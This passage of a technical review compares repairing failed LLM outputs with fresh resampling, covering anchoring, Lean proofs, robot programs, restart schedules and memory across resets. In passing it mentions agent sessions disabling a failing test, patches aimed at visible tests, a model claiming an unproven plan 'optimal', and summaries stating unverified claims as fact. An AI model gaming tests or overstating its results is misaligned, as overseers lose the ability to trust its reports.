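More rules passing the check doesn't necessarily mean better translations of the law. Someone using this system would keep the first logical version, which changes only when stage one is repaired. Claude identified stage three as the faulty one in 55% of its traffic diagnoses and 60% of its wildlife diagnoses. Repairing that stage changes only the second logical version, which exists for the check, so the first version may already have been right in those cases. One of the researchers reviewed 25 rules from Claude's runs without seeing the solver's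 verdicts, and judged the first version faithful for 13 of the 14 that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed. Many of the successful repairs may therefore have removed false alarms without improving the translation, which is still useful if a failed check would otherwise lead someone to discard a good one.

### Why GPT-5.2 kept blaming stage one

GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to stage one in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses. Each such diagnosis made the pipeline redo all three translations, so scoped repair became full regeneration plus a diagnosis call. This explains why scoped repair needed more calls than regeneration and did no better.

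The prompt told the model to examine stage one first and stop as soon as it found a problem. Amrollahi and colleagues removed that order and asked GPT-5.2 to consider all the stages together. The share of diagnoses that placed the fault in stage one fell from 84% to 9% on the 58 traffic rules that had failed the initial check, and from 96% to 16% on 25 wildlife rules. The order therefore accounts for most of GPT-5.2's tendency to place the fault in stage one. It doesn't account for all of the difference between the models, because Claude received the same ordered prompt and placed the fault there in only 25% of its traffic diagnoses and 32% of its wildlife diagnoses.

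The new prompt may have overcorrected, making GPT-5.2 blame stage one too rarely. When Claude diagnosed GPT's translations during repair runs, it blamed stage one nearly half the time, compared with 9% and 16% for GPT-5.2 with the new prompt. The researchers didn't run any repairs based on the new diagnoses, so it is unknown whether those diagnoses were more useful. The evidence that better diagnosis helps is that replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude for that step alone raised the traffic total from 124 to 136 and nearly halved the calls per repaired rule.

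Even Claude's diagnoses were far from perfect. Without seeing them, the researcher who reviewed the 11 failed rules also marked where each had first lost its meaning, and the researcher and Claude agreed on 7. With so few cases and one reviewer, this is only a rough measure of accuracy.

Across the two sets of rules and two models, all three repair methods failed on 26 rules in at least one combination. Some of these rules needed a concept that the fixed logical vocabulary didn't contain, so the two formalisations used different substitutes. This is a search-space error, and rerunning a stage can't fix it because the vocabulary would stay the same. Fixing it requires adding the missing concept, but the diagnosis prompt lists only the three translations as possible causes.

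### Letting separate scores choose the stage

If each part of an output has its own score, a low score shows where to start. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use this approach in DAFI, an agent that interprets features found by a sparse autoencoder. These features are patterns in a language model's internal activity that researchers hope correspond to recognisable concepts. DAFI describes what text activates a feature, what words the feature makes more likely when amplified, and how the two are connected. A feature might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely".

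DAFI scores the three descriptions separately and uses the results to choose a repair:

| Failure signal | Repair | What runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that should activate the feature don't | Narrow the input description and write new test texts | Input tests and scoring |
| Similar texts that shouldn't activate it do | Add exclusions and write harder test texts | Input tests and scoring |
| The output description misses promoted words or covers suppressed ones | Gather more evidence, change the test prompts or revise the description | Everything from amplifying the feature to judging the connection |
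| The connection is wrong or lacks evidence | Revise the description, or amplify the feature under different conditions | The connection, or everything from amplification onwards if it needs new evidence |
| One score improves but another falls | Restore the best earlier version and try another kind of repair, or stop | Only the failed part |

When the connection scores badly, the agent still has to judge whether the description is wrong or the evidence is too thin. The agent also seems to redo too little after the first two failures. The description of the connection depends on the input description, but the table doesn't list judging the connection again as a step when the input description changes. If the agent followed the table literally, an old connection could remain beside a new input description. DAFI keeps the three descriptions from a round together when it selects the best result,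 but that wouldn't correct a mismatch within a round.

After up to ten rounds, the number of features whose three descriptions all passed rose from 20 to 200 out of 250. The agent averaged about three rounds per feature, and only 8 features reached the limit. These results show that the loop improves the scores it targets, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare selective reruns with full ones. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used about 13.3 million tokens per feature when it had no budget restriction, compared with DAFI's 0.76 million. However, Claude Code's instructions also allowed it to rerun only the changed steps and those after them, so the difference in token use can't be attributed to selective reruns.

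## Repairing a failed attempt or starting afresh

Once a pipeline has selected a stage to rerun, it can either show the model the failed output and ask for a correction or send the original input again. Many papers report that repair works, but they often compare a loop of several attempts with a single attempt. Several attempts usually beat one even without any diagnosis, so a fair test compares a loop of eight retries with eight fresh samples checked by the same verifier.

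Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) deserve the credit for pressing this comparison, in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They found that repair brought modest gains once the repair calls counted against the budget, and that it was often no better than drawing extra independent samples. The models they tested, and therefore their numbers, are long out of date, but the later studies of code, proofs and robot programs all cite them for the point.

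An "equal budget" for repair and fresh attempts can mean several things. Matching the number of attempts favours repair, because a repair prompt includes the failed output and often an error message, so each repair uses more tokens than a fresh attempt. Some comparisons don't match even the number of attempts, as seems to have happened in Magenta's test on the IMO problems.

### Anchoring in small code models

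Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested repair in the way that a drug trial tests a pill, with a placebo. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, wrote programs for the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of the MBPP problems with many more tests. When the first program failed, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

- Resampling repeated the original task and added nothing.
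- The placebo added the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong.
- Feedback added the failed program and the test output, including the failing input, the expected result and the actual result.
- Reflection added the same material as feedback and told the model to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

All four conditions started from the same first attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after eight retries, with thousands of output tokens in brackets.

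| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Resampling | 74.9 (63) | 77.8 (76) | 82.0 (49) |
| Placebo | 68.8 (90) | 70.9 (89) | 80.2 (59) |
| Feedback | 68.8 (129) | 73.5 (84) | 81.0 (55) |
| Reflection | 68.8 (345) | 74.3 (284) | 82.8 (122) |

At 1.5B parameters, feedback adds 12 percentage points over a single attempt, but resampling adds 18, and the 6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). At 7B, the four conditions are statistically tied, with reflection ahead by 0.8 points but using 2.5 times as many output tokens as resampling.

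Feedback from the test output did not significantly improve results over the placebo at any model size. A benefit of two or three points could still exist, since the 3B model did 2.6 points better with feedback than with the placebo. The feedback quoted failing inputs from the same tests that scored the programs, so any leak of answers would have helped it. This makes the lack of a significant improvement more convincing.

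Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed output tends to reproduce it with small changes. When the model could see its previous program, between 33% and 68% of retries were near-identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. A near-copy of a wrong program is usually a wasted attempt. Reflection reduced the share of near-copies by about a third compared with feedback, but not enough to beat resampling.

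Verma also checked other explanations. Adding two solved examples from other tasks made no detectable difference, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from long prompts distracting small models. The models ran with compressed weights, which might have made them worse at using long prompts, but the 1.5B model showed almost the same gap with uncompressed weights. The gap also appeared in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the placebo scored 13.8 points below resampling at 1.3B and 4.5 points below at 6.7B.

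Across these six configurations, the penalty for seeing the failed program shrinks as the first-attempt success rate rises, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma treats this as a description rather than a law, since there are only six points and two of them are the same model at different precision. Some of the trend also comes from how the penalty is calculated, because a weaker model fails more first attempts, which leaves more tasks on which the conditions can differ. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks that needed a retry gives 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations, with no clear trend among them, then 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. The penalty still seems to shrink for the stronger models, but the evidence for a smooth relationship over the whole range is weaker than the correlation suggests.

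### Separating the proof, the error and the instruction

A repair prompt usually combines several components. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated them on competition problems in Lean. They kept the same failed proof for each theorem and varied the rest of the prompt. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its long-reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist prover. The problems were hard, with Qwen's estimated success rate below 25% for a single attempt. They sampled four independent attempts per prompt and counted a problem as solved if Lean accepted any of them.

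| What the prompt contained besides the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to complete the code | 15 | 29 |
| An instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Instruction, notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Instruction, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
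| Instruction, notice, failed proof and another problem's error message | 26 | 16 |
| Instruction, notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Thirty of the problems in both sets use notation that the current Lean library can't read, so no prompt could solve them. Leaving them out doesn't change the conclusions.

The equal-budget comparison tests the instruction alone against full repair, which includes the failed proof and its error message. Qwen solved 45 problems with the instruction alone and 40 with repair, a difference that could easily be chance. It produced nearly as many accepted proofs with repair (106 out of 668 draws, against 110), but they covered fewer problems. DeepSeek-Prover did clearly worse with repair, solving 12 problems instead of 34.

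Qwen's results also show how an error message can help repair without giving it an advantage over a fresh draw. With the notice alone, Qwen solved 33 problems. Adding the failed proof cut this to 18, and adding the error message as well raised it to 40. The message more than doubled the number of solved problems, but most of that gain only made up for the loss from showing the failed proof. A fresh draw avoids that loss because it doesn't include the failed proof.

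The content of the message mattered here, since an error message from another problem raised the total only to 26. Without the failed proof, the right message had no such advantage. Qwen solved 41 problems with the right message, 39 with a random wrong message, and 47 with a wrong message of similar type and length.

Much of Qwen's recovery came on the fifty problems where its failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an old version of the language that the checker rejects. On those problems, the error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25, though fresh attempts solved 31. On the other 117 problems, the message raised the number from 10 to 15, which could be chance. Showing Qwen a Lean 3 proof made it use Lean 3 syntax more often, and the error message then pointed out the mistake.

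Li and Li offer a partial explanation for why DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from its error messages. In 18 of its failed proofs, the message flagged an unknown name that had been valid in the 2024 library but has since changed. The model may have been unable to supply the new name, so naming the defect isn't always enough for a repair.

Both models solved more theorems when their own failed proof in the prompt was replaced with a failed proof of another theorem. The number solved rose from 18 to 42 for Qwen and from 14 to 33 for DeepSeek-Prover. Exact copies of the model's own failed proof fell from 16.6% to 0.6% of draws for Qwen and from 60.8% to 1.6% for DeepSeek-Prover. The harm therefore comes from including the model's own failed proof, not from including just any failed proof. Li and Li do not claim that copying causes the failures, because something else in the prompt could cause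 both.

The first two rows of the table show why the choice of baseline matters. Adding one sentence of instruction to the bare request raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 15 to 45. If Li and Li had compared repair only with the bare request, repair would have led by 40 to 15. Without the instruction, the same repair prompt solved 28 problems, so about half of that lead came from the instruction, which also helps when the prompt contains no failed attempt. Putting a string of random words before the instruction gave between 42 and 49 solved problems, depending on the string, so small differences between prompts in this experiment mean little.

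### Longer runs

One round of repair might be too few, so Li and Li also let each model continue for up to 64 attempts. Each repair prompt contained as many of the most recent failed proofs, with their error messages, as fit in a fixed space. Each model worked on its own set of 11 problems, with ten repair runs per problem. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Attempts | Qwen, fresh draws | Qwen, repair | DeepSeek-Prover, fresh draws | DeepSeek-Prover, repair |
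|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.8 | 25.5 | 22.9 | 10.9 |
| 16 | 45.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 14.5 |
| 64 | 62.8 | 44.5 | 75.3 | 24.5 |

Qwen's repair runs kept up with fresh draws for the first few attempts and then fell behind. The final gap is uncertain because there were only 11 problems, and the 95% interval runs from 42 points behind to 5 points ahead. DeepSeek-Prover's gap on its own problem set is far too large to be due to chance.

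The failed proofs were again the main problem. When the history contained error messages but no proofs, Qwen solved 63.6% and DeepSeek-Prover 67.3%, and neither figure differs clearly from fresh draws. When the history contained both proofs and messages, 66% of Qwen's attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof, compared with none when it contained only messages. Dropping the failed output removed the penalty even when the messages stayed, which bears on what a pipeline should carry across a reset.

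Repair compares even worse with fresh draws when tokens are counted. Qwen's repair attempts averaged about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh draw. With a cap of 200,000 total tokens, repair trailed fresh draws by 26 points for Qwen and by more than 70 for DeepSeek-Prover. Counting only output tokens favors repair most, and on that measure repair and fresh draws were level for Qwen at 20,000 tokens.

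### Diagnosis with newer models

*DecompGym* suggests the opposite. It tested 12 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as coding agents on 81 optimisation tasks. Under one policy, the model responded to a failure by starting a new session from the original task. Under the other, the same model first read the failed program, its output and the verifier's reasons, and wrote advice. The next attempt received both the old program and the advice. Each policy allowed ten attempts in total.

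Reflection turned 117 of its 176 retries into successes (66%), compared with 110 of 281 for regeneration (39%). These percentages overstate the difference, because each policy stops as soon as it succeeds, so the slower policy makes more retries, many of them on tasks it repeatedly fails. It's better to count tasks, and by that measure reflection mostly succeeded sooner. Of the same 119 initial failures, reflection had fixed 94 after a single retry and regeneration 67, but by the tenth attempt the totals were 117 and 110.

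Reflection helped most when the feedback identified the defect. In one check, called an audit, a language model read the program to see whether it followed the required method. After an audit rejection, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases with reflection and in 38 of 101 with regeneration. When the program followed the method but its answer wasn't good enough, the feedback was only that the result had to improve, and reflection fixed 25 of 64 cases.

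In one case, the auditor rejected a plan for cutting pieces from standard lengths of stock. Claude Sonnet 5's program used 87 lengths, the fewest possible, and labelled the plan "optimal". But the program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated, so it hadn't proved that no better plan existed. The auditor's explanation pointed this out. The next program also used 87 lengths, but claimed optimality only after checking a lower bound. Without the explanation, the same model repeated the unproven claim in all ten attempts.

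After one retry, reflection led by 27 tasks, 17 of them from Claude Sonnet 5, which also made 92 of the study's 96 unproven claims. If otherwise good answers with unproven claims count as passes, 97 first attempts failed. One retry fixed 76 of them with reflection and 68 without, which reduces the lead to 8 tasks. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly inadequate answers, solved 75 tasks in the first three attempts with reflection and 76 without.

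The reflection policy also adds the old program and the advice together, and the agent never saw the advice alone, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The budgets match attempts rather than tokens, and reflection used more tokens for nine of the eleven models with comparable counts. Still, these agents recovered quickly after seeing their failed programs, which is evidence against the idea that showing a failed output always hurts.

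### Guidance for a robot arm

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) found a larger advantage for feedback, but also found that diagnosis probably wasn't the reason. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for a simulated robot arm to lift or stack cubes. After each failure, a set of rules assigned one of 14 labels, and a lookup table matched the label to short prewritten instructions. For example, if the arm had gripped a cube without raising it, the model was instructed to call the lifting function after the grasp. The scene then returned to its starting state, and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

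The same 252 initial failures went through each method, with up to five retries.

| What the model received on each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 68.3% |
| Instructions matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions from failures with a different label | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of instructions per task | 86.1% |
| Matched instructions and the failed program to edit | 21.4% |

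Instructions matched to the type of failure beat plain resampling by 17 points, and the lead was almost as large with equal token budgets. But instructions for the wrong type of failure did just as well, and so did a fixed set. The gain seems to have come from general advice about the task, which the model could use without failing first. In another test on 700 new scenes, putting the fixed guidance in the prompt from the start, along with a longer general instruction, raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, the model had solved 92.4% of the scenes with this prompt, compared with 89.6% with matched instructions and 73.1% with resampling.

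The wrong instructions did worse than resampling. In an earlier comparison, generic instructions of the same length recovered 30 percentage points fewer failures than resampling. In a nut-picking task, the arm had to grip the rim, but the instruction for a failed grasp was to grip the centre. Matched instructions recovered 82.5% of those failures, while resampling recovered 97.5%. Matched instructions also did about 20 points worse than resampling on a lifting task with the objects in shifted positions and the model at a low temperature, and Aphale and Singh don't explain why.

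Editing the failed program gave the worst result in the table. This result is consistent with anchoring, and the edited programs changed less than fresh ones. However, the editing prompt also had a different instruction, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the old program.

### When finding the first wrong step pays off

The evidence against repair comes mostly from single programs and proofs, where a model has a fair chance of succeeding from scratch. That chance can be tiny when a task takes a long chain of steps, and knowing which step first went wrong could help a great deal.

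Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and one wrong step spoils everything after it. A complete attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^{10}$, so redrawing the whole solution takes 1,024 attempts on average. Now suppose a perfect diagnosis names the first wrong step after each failure. The pipeline keeps the steps before it and redraws from there. Each step will be the first wrong one once on average before it comes out right, so ten steps cause ten failures. The final success makes eleven attempts. In general, with $n$ steps and probability $p$ for each, the two averages are

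$$\frac{1}{p^n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\frac{n(1-p)}{p}.$$

For two steps at $p = 0.5$, the averages are four attempts and three, so on a short task the diagnosis saves little.

Errors in the diagnosis change the average of eleven attempts, and the effect depends on whether the diagnosis names a step too early or too late. If it always names the step just before the faulty one, the pipeline throws away a good step each time and has to draw it again, which raises the average to 56 attempts. If it is always two steps too early, the average is 365. Always going back to the beginning gives an average of 1,024 again.

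Naming a step that is too late is worse, because the pipeline then keeps the wrong step and nothing it writes afterwards can succeed. If every diagnosis is late, the loop never finishes, although plain redrawing would eventually succeed. If each diagnosis independently has a 50% chance of being late, the loop still needs only 21 attempts on average. Even with a diagnoser that is right 22% of the time, the rate at which GPT-5.5 found the exact step in failed software engineering runs, the loop would need only about 47 attempts if the misses were independent. They may well not be, since a model that overlooks a mistake once is likely to overlook it again.

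Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, developed a theory of the more usual case, where the failed attempts stay in the prompt. In their model, reflection marks a step as wrong after each failure, and the mark makes that step less likely next time. If $\ell_0(a \mid h)$ is the original score of next step $a$ after earlier steps $h$, the new score is

$$\ell(a \mid h) = \ell_0(a \mid h) - \eta\, n(h,a),$$

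where $n(h,a)$ is the number of marks against that step and $\eta > 0$ sets how strongly the model reacts. With $\eta = 0.5$, four marks reduce the step's odds against an unmarked alternative to about 14% of what they were.

They prove that this kind of search can solve problems where the chance of a fresh success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, using a number of attempts that grows only polynomially. The main term in their bound is

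$$\frac{nW}{p_r\,\eta}\log\frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Here $W$ is the largest number of possible next steps at any point, $p_r$ is the chance that reflection identifies the first wrong step, and $\gamma$ is the smallest chance that the model gives a right next step. Reflection needn't be very reliable, because halving $p_r$ only doubles this term.

The advantage disappears if reflection notices mistakes too late. If each wrong start has at least two continuations at every step, and reflection can mark only steps in the second half of a solution until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, the chance of a right first step stays the same for $2^{n/2}$ attempts, or about a million for a 40-step solution. When reflection is at most $\Delta$ steps late, the main term grows by a factor of $1 + W + \dots + W^{\Delta}$, which is 15 with two options per step and a delay of three. In this case, the blame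 must also move to an earlier step once the later ones run out, or the loop can get stuck as it did in the ten-step example. Occasional false alarms do less damage, since the bound stays polynomial if the number of false alarms against each right step is polynomial.

In Verma's experiment and in Li and Li's, showing the model its failed output made it more likely to write that output again. This anchoring suggests that small models often repeat a marked step, contrary to a central assumption that marking a step makes the model avoid it. Wolf and colleagues also prove that raising the score of a wrong step lowers the chance of a right answer, which may describe what happens in an anchored retry. This connection is a conjecture, because neither experiment measured the scores of individual steps.

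The theory also assumes that the model never resumes from a point it has already marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues tested this assumption on competition maths problems with three small reasoning models. With random sampling, the 1.5B model resumed from such a point in 48% of its failed runs, the 7B model in 38% and the 14B model in 28%. This decline with size fits with Verma's finding that seeing a failed program harms stronger models less. But the test included only failed runs, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

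### What might reconcile the results

Four conditions could explain why repair loses in some studies and wins in others. The evidence for them is uneven.

The best-tested factor is whether the model sees its failed output. Verma tested this directly, as did Li and Li, and both studies found that seeing the output hurt performance, except in Verma's strongest models, where the effect was too small to detect. All the models in these two studies were small or had their reasoning mode off. In *DecompGym*, the agents saw their old programs and did well, but nobody tried hiding the program while keeping the advice. It is therefore unknown whether anchoring on a failed attempt hurts current frontier models.

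Verma suggests that baseline ability might matter because a stronger model's failed attempt is a better starting point for a repair. The correlation across six configurations supports this interpretation but doesn't test it. He also suggests that the penalty might disappear in models not much larger than 7B. Li and Li found a clear penalty in a 27B model, but they had selected hard problems, so its failed proofs may also have been poor starting points. If so, ability on the particular task matters more than model size. No experiment has yet tested Verma's interpretation directly by giving one model failed attempts of different quality on the same problem.

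It also seems to matter whether the feedback is specific about the defect. Li and Li tested this by swapping error messages. The right message helped Qwen when the failed proof was in the prompt, but had no clear effect without the proof, and it didn't help DeepSeek-Prover. In the robot study, Aphale and Singh saw no benefit from matching the instructions to the failure. The strongest evidence that specific feedback helps is the high success rate after audit rejections in *DecompGym*, but the failures that received specific feedback were also of a different kind from those that didn't. Adding a missing bound check may be easier than finding a better solution. Giving agents the same failures with and without the auditor's explanation would show whether the explanation itself helps.

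Of these conditions, the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed has the most theory behind it and the least direct evidence. When fresh attempts usually work, a diagnosis adds little and can do harm, as with the nut. In the robot study, a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, recovered 52 of 55 stacking failures whether or not it received instructions. Outside information is more useful when a model repeats the same mistake in nearly every fresh attempt, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with its optimality claims. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 79 of the 81 tasks within ten fresh attempts, compared with 80 with reflection, so its chance of a fresh success was low on some tasks but rarely zero. None of these studies grouped tasks by that chance in advance and then compared repair with resampling in each group.

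Li and Li cite Requena and colleagues (2026), who found that repeated refinement proved theorems with fewer samples and at lower cost than repeated single attempts. Their agent used frontier models, could search a library of known results, and managed what stayed in its prompt. Any of those differences could explain the better result. For example, a library search could have given DeepSeek-Prover the new names that were missing from its error messages.

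## Resetting, carrying lessons forward and stopping

When the task is to write a single program or proof, starting over means sending the original prompt again. An agent that has worked for an hour has edited files, settled on a plan and perhaps sent emails. A reset can undo some of that and leave the rest in place.

| What to reset | How | What the reset removes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Open a new session | Failed outputs and misreadings that would otherwise stay in the prompt |
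| Working files | Restore a saved copy | Wrong or half-finished edits |
| Plan | Ask for a new breakdown of the task | An unsuitable approach |
| Random start | Draw again or change the seed | An unlucky starting point |
| Outside world | Reverse the action, if possible | A booking, perhaps, but not an email that someone has read |

Resetting one part of a pipeline's state doesn't reset the others. For example, if the last session disabled a failing test, the test will still be disabled when a new session starts in the same folder.

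### When restarting pays

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out the theory of restarting in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices and always returns a correct answer, but its running time varies. Suppose a run finishes in 10 steps with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes 1,000. Letting it run takes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 802 steps on average. Restarting any run that hasn't finished after 10 steps takes five runs on average, or 50 steps.

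If we know the distribution of running times, the best policy uses the same cutoff every time. Let $q(t)$ be the probability that a run finishes within $t$ steps. A cutoff of $t$ then costs an average of

$$\frac{1}{q(t)}\left(t-\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}q(s)\right)$$

steps. The bracket is the average length of a run, counting those that reach the cutoff, and $1/q(t)$ is the average number of runs. In the example, a cutoff of 20 costs 90 steps, and a cutoff of 9 never succeeds. Restarting helps here because a run that hasn't finished after 10 steps still has 990 to go. It makes no difference if the chance of finishing is the same at every step.

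For an unknown distribution, Luby and colleagues gave a fixed schedule of cutoffs:

$$1,1,2,1,1,2,4,1,1,2,1,1,2,4,8,\dots$$

Each longer list consists of two copies of the previous one, followed by a cutoff twice as long as the longest so far. If the best fixed cutoff takes $\ell$ steps on average, this schedule takes at most a constant multiple of $\ell\log\ell$. In the example, it takes about 325 steps, because the first 64 go to runs too short to succeed. With 10 steps as the unit instead of 1, it takes about 70. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) notes that solvers for logic and constraint problems use restarts of this kind.

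The schedule can also make an algorithm slower. If every run takes exactly 1,000 steps, using the schedule raises the total to 11,240 steps. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives fixed running times as a case where the original algorithm can be faster without the schedule.

Several assumptions behind these figures may not hold for language models. The theory treats runs as independent draws from one distribution. Resending the same prompt comes close to that, but adding a lesson from the last failure changes the distribution, for better or worse. The theory also assumes a Las Vegas algorithm, which stops only when it has a right answer. A model often finishes quickly with a wrong one, so the loop relies on its verifier to catch errors.

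When an agent restarts, it loses any progress it hasn't saved, and the provider has to reprocess text it had already stored. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that rereading stored text typically costs a tenth as much as processing new input and a hundredth as much as generating output.

There is some evidence that long runs are a bad sign. *Re²* (2026) trains a model to abandon a line of reasoning and start over. With ordinary training, wrong chains of reasoning were noticeably longer than right ones, because many failed attempts kept extending or patching a flawed start.

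### Conversations that lock in an early mistake

Resetting can also help in conversations with users. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that continuing a conversation after the model has gone off track is ineffective, and that repeating the same information in a new conversation might work much better. It also suggests asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new session. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as the model committing early to a wrong reading of an incomplete request. It also cites work in which removing all of the model's replies from the conversation sometimes did not lower quality.

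*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes that explanation. It attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and adds a second model that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions. Repeating the same words in a new session should help if the old replies are the cause, but if the request is ambiguous, the model may well misread it again, and the user has to clarify it. Consolidating gathers scattered details into one message but can't supply details the user never gave.

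A reset can also keep the start of the old reasoning. *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) restarted stored chains of reasoning at different steps. Choosing the step with a trained model worked better than choosing it uniformly at random, but had no detectable advantage over always restarting near the end. So an earlier restart isn't necessarily better, even if many failures begin early.

h1, the system that Moalla and colleagues built, offers more direct evidence on how often to clear the conversation. It proves theorems in Lean. A model edits a proof file over a number of turns, and a checker then examines the file. If the checker rejects it, the model continues in a new context that contains the current file, the feedback and a summary of the last session. h1 therefore resets the conversation and keeps the working file. The table shows how many problems it solved, out of 100 in each set, with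 different numbers of turns between resets.

| Turns between resets | Gemini 3 Flash, competition problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro, advanced algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

Resetting after every turn also cost about twice as much per solved problem as resetting after ten. Very long sessions made good use of stored text but solved fewer problems. Moalla and colleagues link this drop to models getting worse as their context grows. The drop in solved problems from 10 turns to 200 is the smaller effect, though it appeared with both models.

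They also compared one long attempt with several complete restarts on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Doing at least as well with three separate attempts cost $202, although repeated attempts reached higher success rates with larger budgets. The long attempt could change its approach while keeping its file, so it already had some of the benefits of a restart.

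Humanfia, another prover, starts a fresh session each round with only the proof file and a reviewer's feedback. With GPT-5.5, it cost about five times as much as h1 to solve the same number of competition problems. Its agent also had to check proofs through shell commands, so fresh sessions may explain only part of the extra cost.

### What to carry across a reset

Many systems pass information from a failed attempt to the next one, on the assumption that this helps. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* An agent built on gpt-5.4-mini tried to fix each of 75 real bugs in Python projects six times, and 181 of these attempts failed. The agent then retried each failed attempt five times, always starting from the original files. One retry used only the original prompt. The other four added, respectively, the transcript of the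 failed attempt, a lesson the model had written from it, an automatic digest of the failing tests, and both the lesson and the digest.

| What the retry added | Passed the bug's tests | Of those, failed other tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Digest | 35.4% | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
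| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

Retries with every kind of memory did better than plain retries on the bug's own tests, by 5.5 to 9.9 points, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from slight harm to a gain of about 19 points. The early results were misleading. On the first 46 bugs, retries with the transcript scored 18.6 points higher than plain retries (p = 0.007), but on the other 29 they scored 5.9 points lower.

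The gains from retries that were given earlier test output look smaller on the wider test suites. Ye and colleagues suggest that this output may lead to patches aimed at the visible tests. Many of the other tests checked only formatting or timing, and the pattern is weaker but still present when those are left out.

Memory seems to have helped more by keeping the agent working than by improving its fixes. The agent changed no source file in 31% of plain retries, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited a relevant file, 44% passed without memory and 46% with the transcript. In a follow-up, telling the agent only that its last attempt had failed made no significant difference. Retries with the transcript solved 12 percentage points more failures than retries with only that notice, the one significant result among twelve comparisons. The results showed no sign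 of the harm that anchoring did to smaller models.

A plain retry cost about 2.1 cents. Including the transcript added 0.4 cents, and including the lesson added 0.9. Each solved failure cost roughly 7.0 cents with plain retries, 6.4 with the transcript and 8.1 with the lesson. With the larger gpt-5.4, the gains were similar in size and even less certain.

The evidence for carrying a summary forward is stronger in h1, where the same task can continue through hundreds of sessions. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, adding the summary step raised the number of solved competition problems from 554 to 598 out of 672. But Moalla and colleagues found two faults in the summaries that could have spoiled later sessions. The summarising model sometimes stated an unverified claim as fact. For example, if the prover had concluded that a theorem was false, the next session could treat this as settled. The summaries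 also reinforced decisions to give up, because a new session tends to stop when the summary describes the problem as impossible.

The revised instructions allow the summary to state as fact only the contents of the file and the checker's feedback. The summary must present everything else as the prover's belief. It must also name the concrete obstacle, such as an unproved inequality, instead of remarking on the difficulty. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts also explained the tools and set other rules, so it's unclear how much the better summaries contributed.

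Keeping a narrower record of each failure may be safer. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Rocq accepts any valid step, even one that doesn't help complete the proof, so a language model reviews the risky steps. If the model rejects a step, the system returns to the last branching point or finished subgoal and records the goal, the abandoned steps and the reason for abandoning them.

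In one case, the prover had fixed its variables before starting an induction, which made the induction hypothesis too weak to use. The record included this diagnosis, and the next attempt succeeded. The system shows each record only when it returns to the same goal. It proved 23% more theorems than the previous best system with the same number of model calls, though some of the gain came from a new method of finding relevant lemmas.

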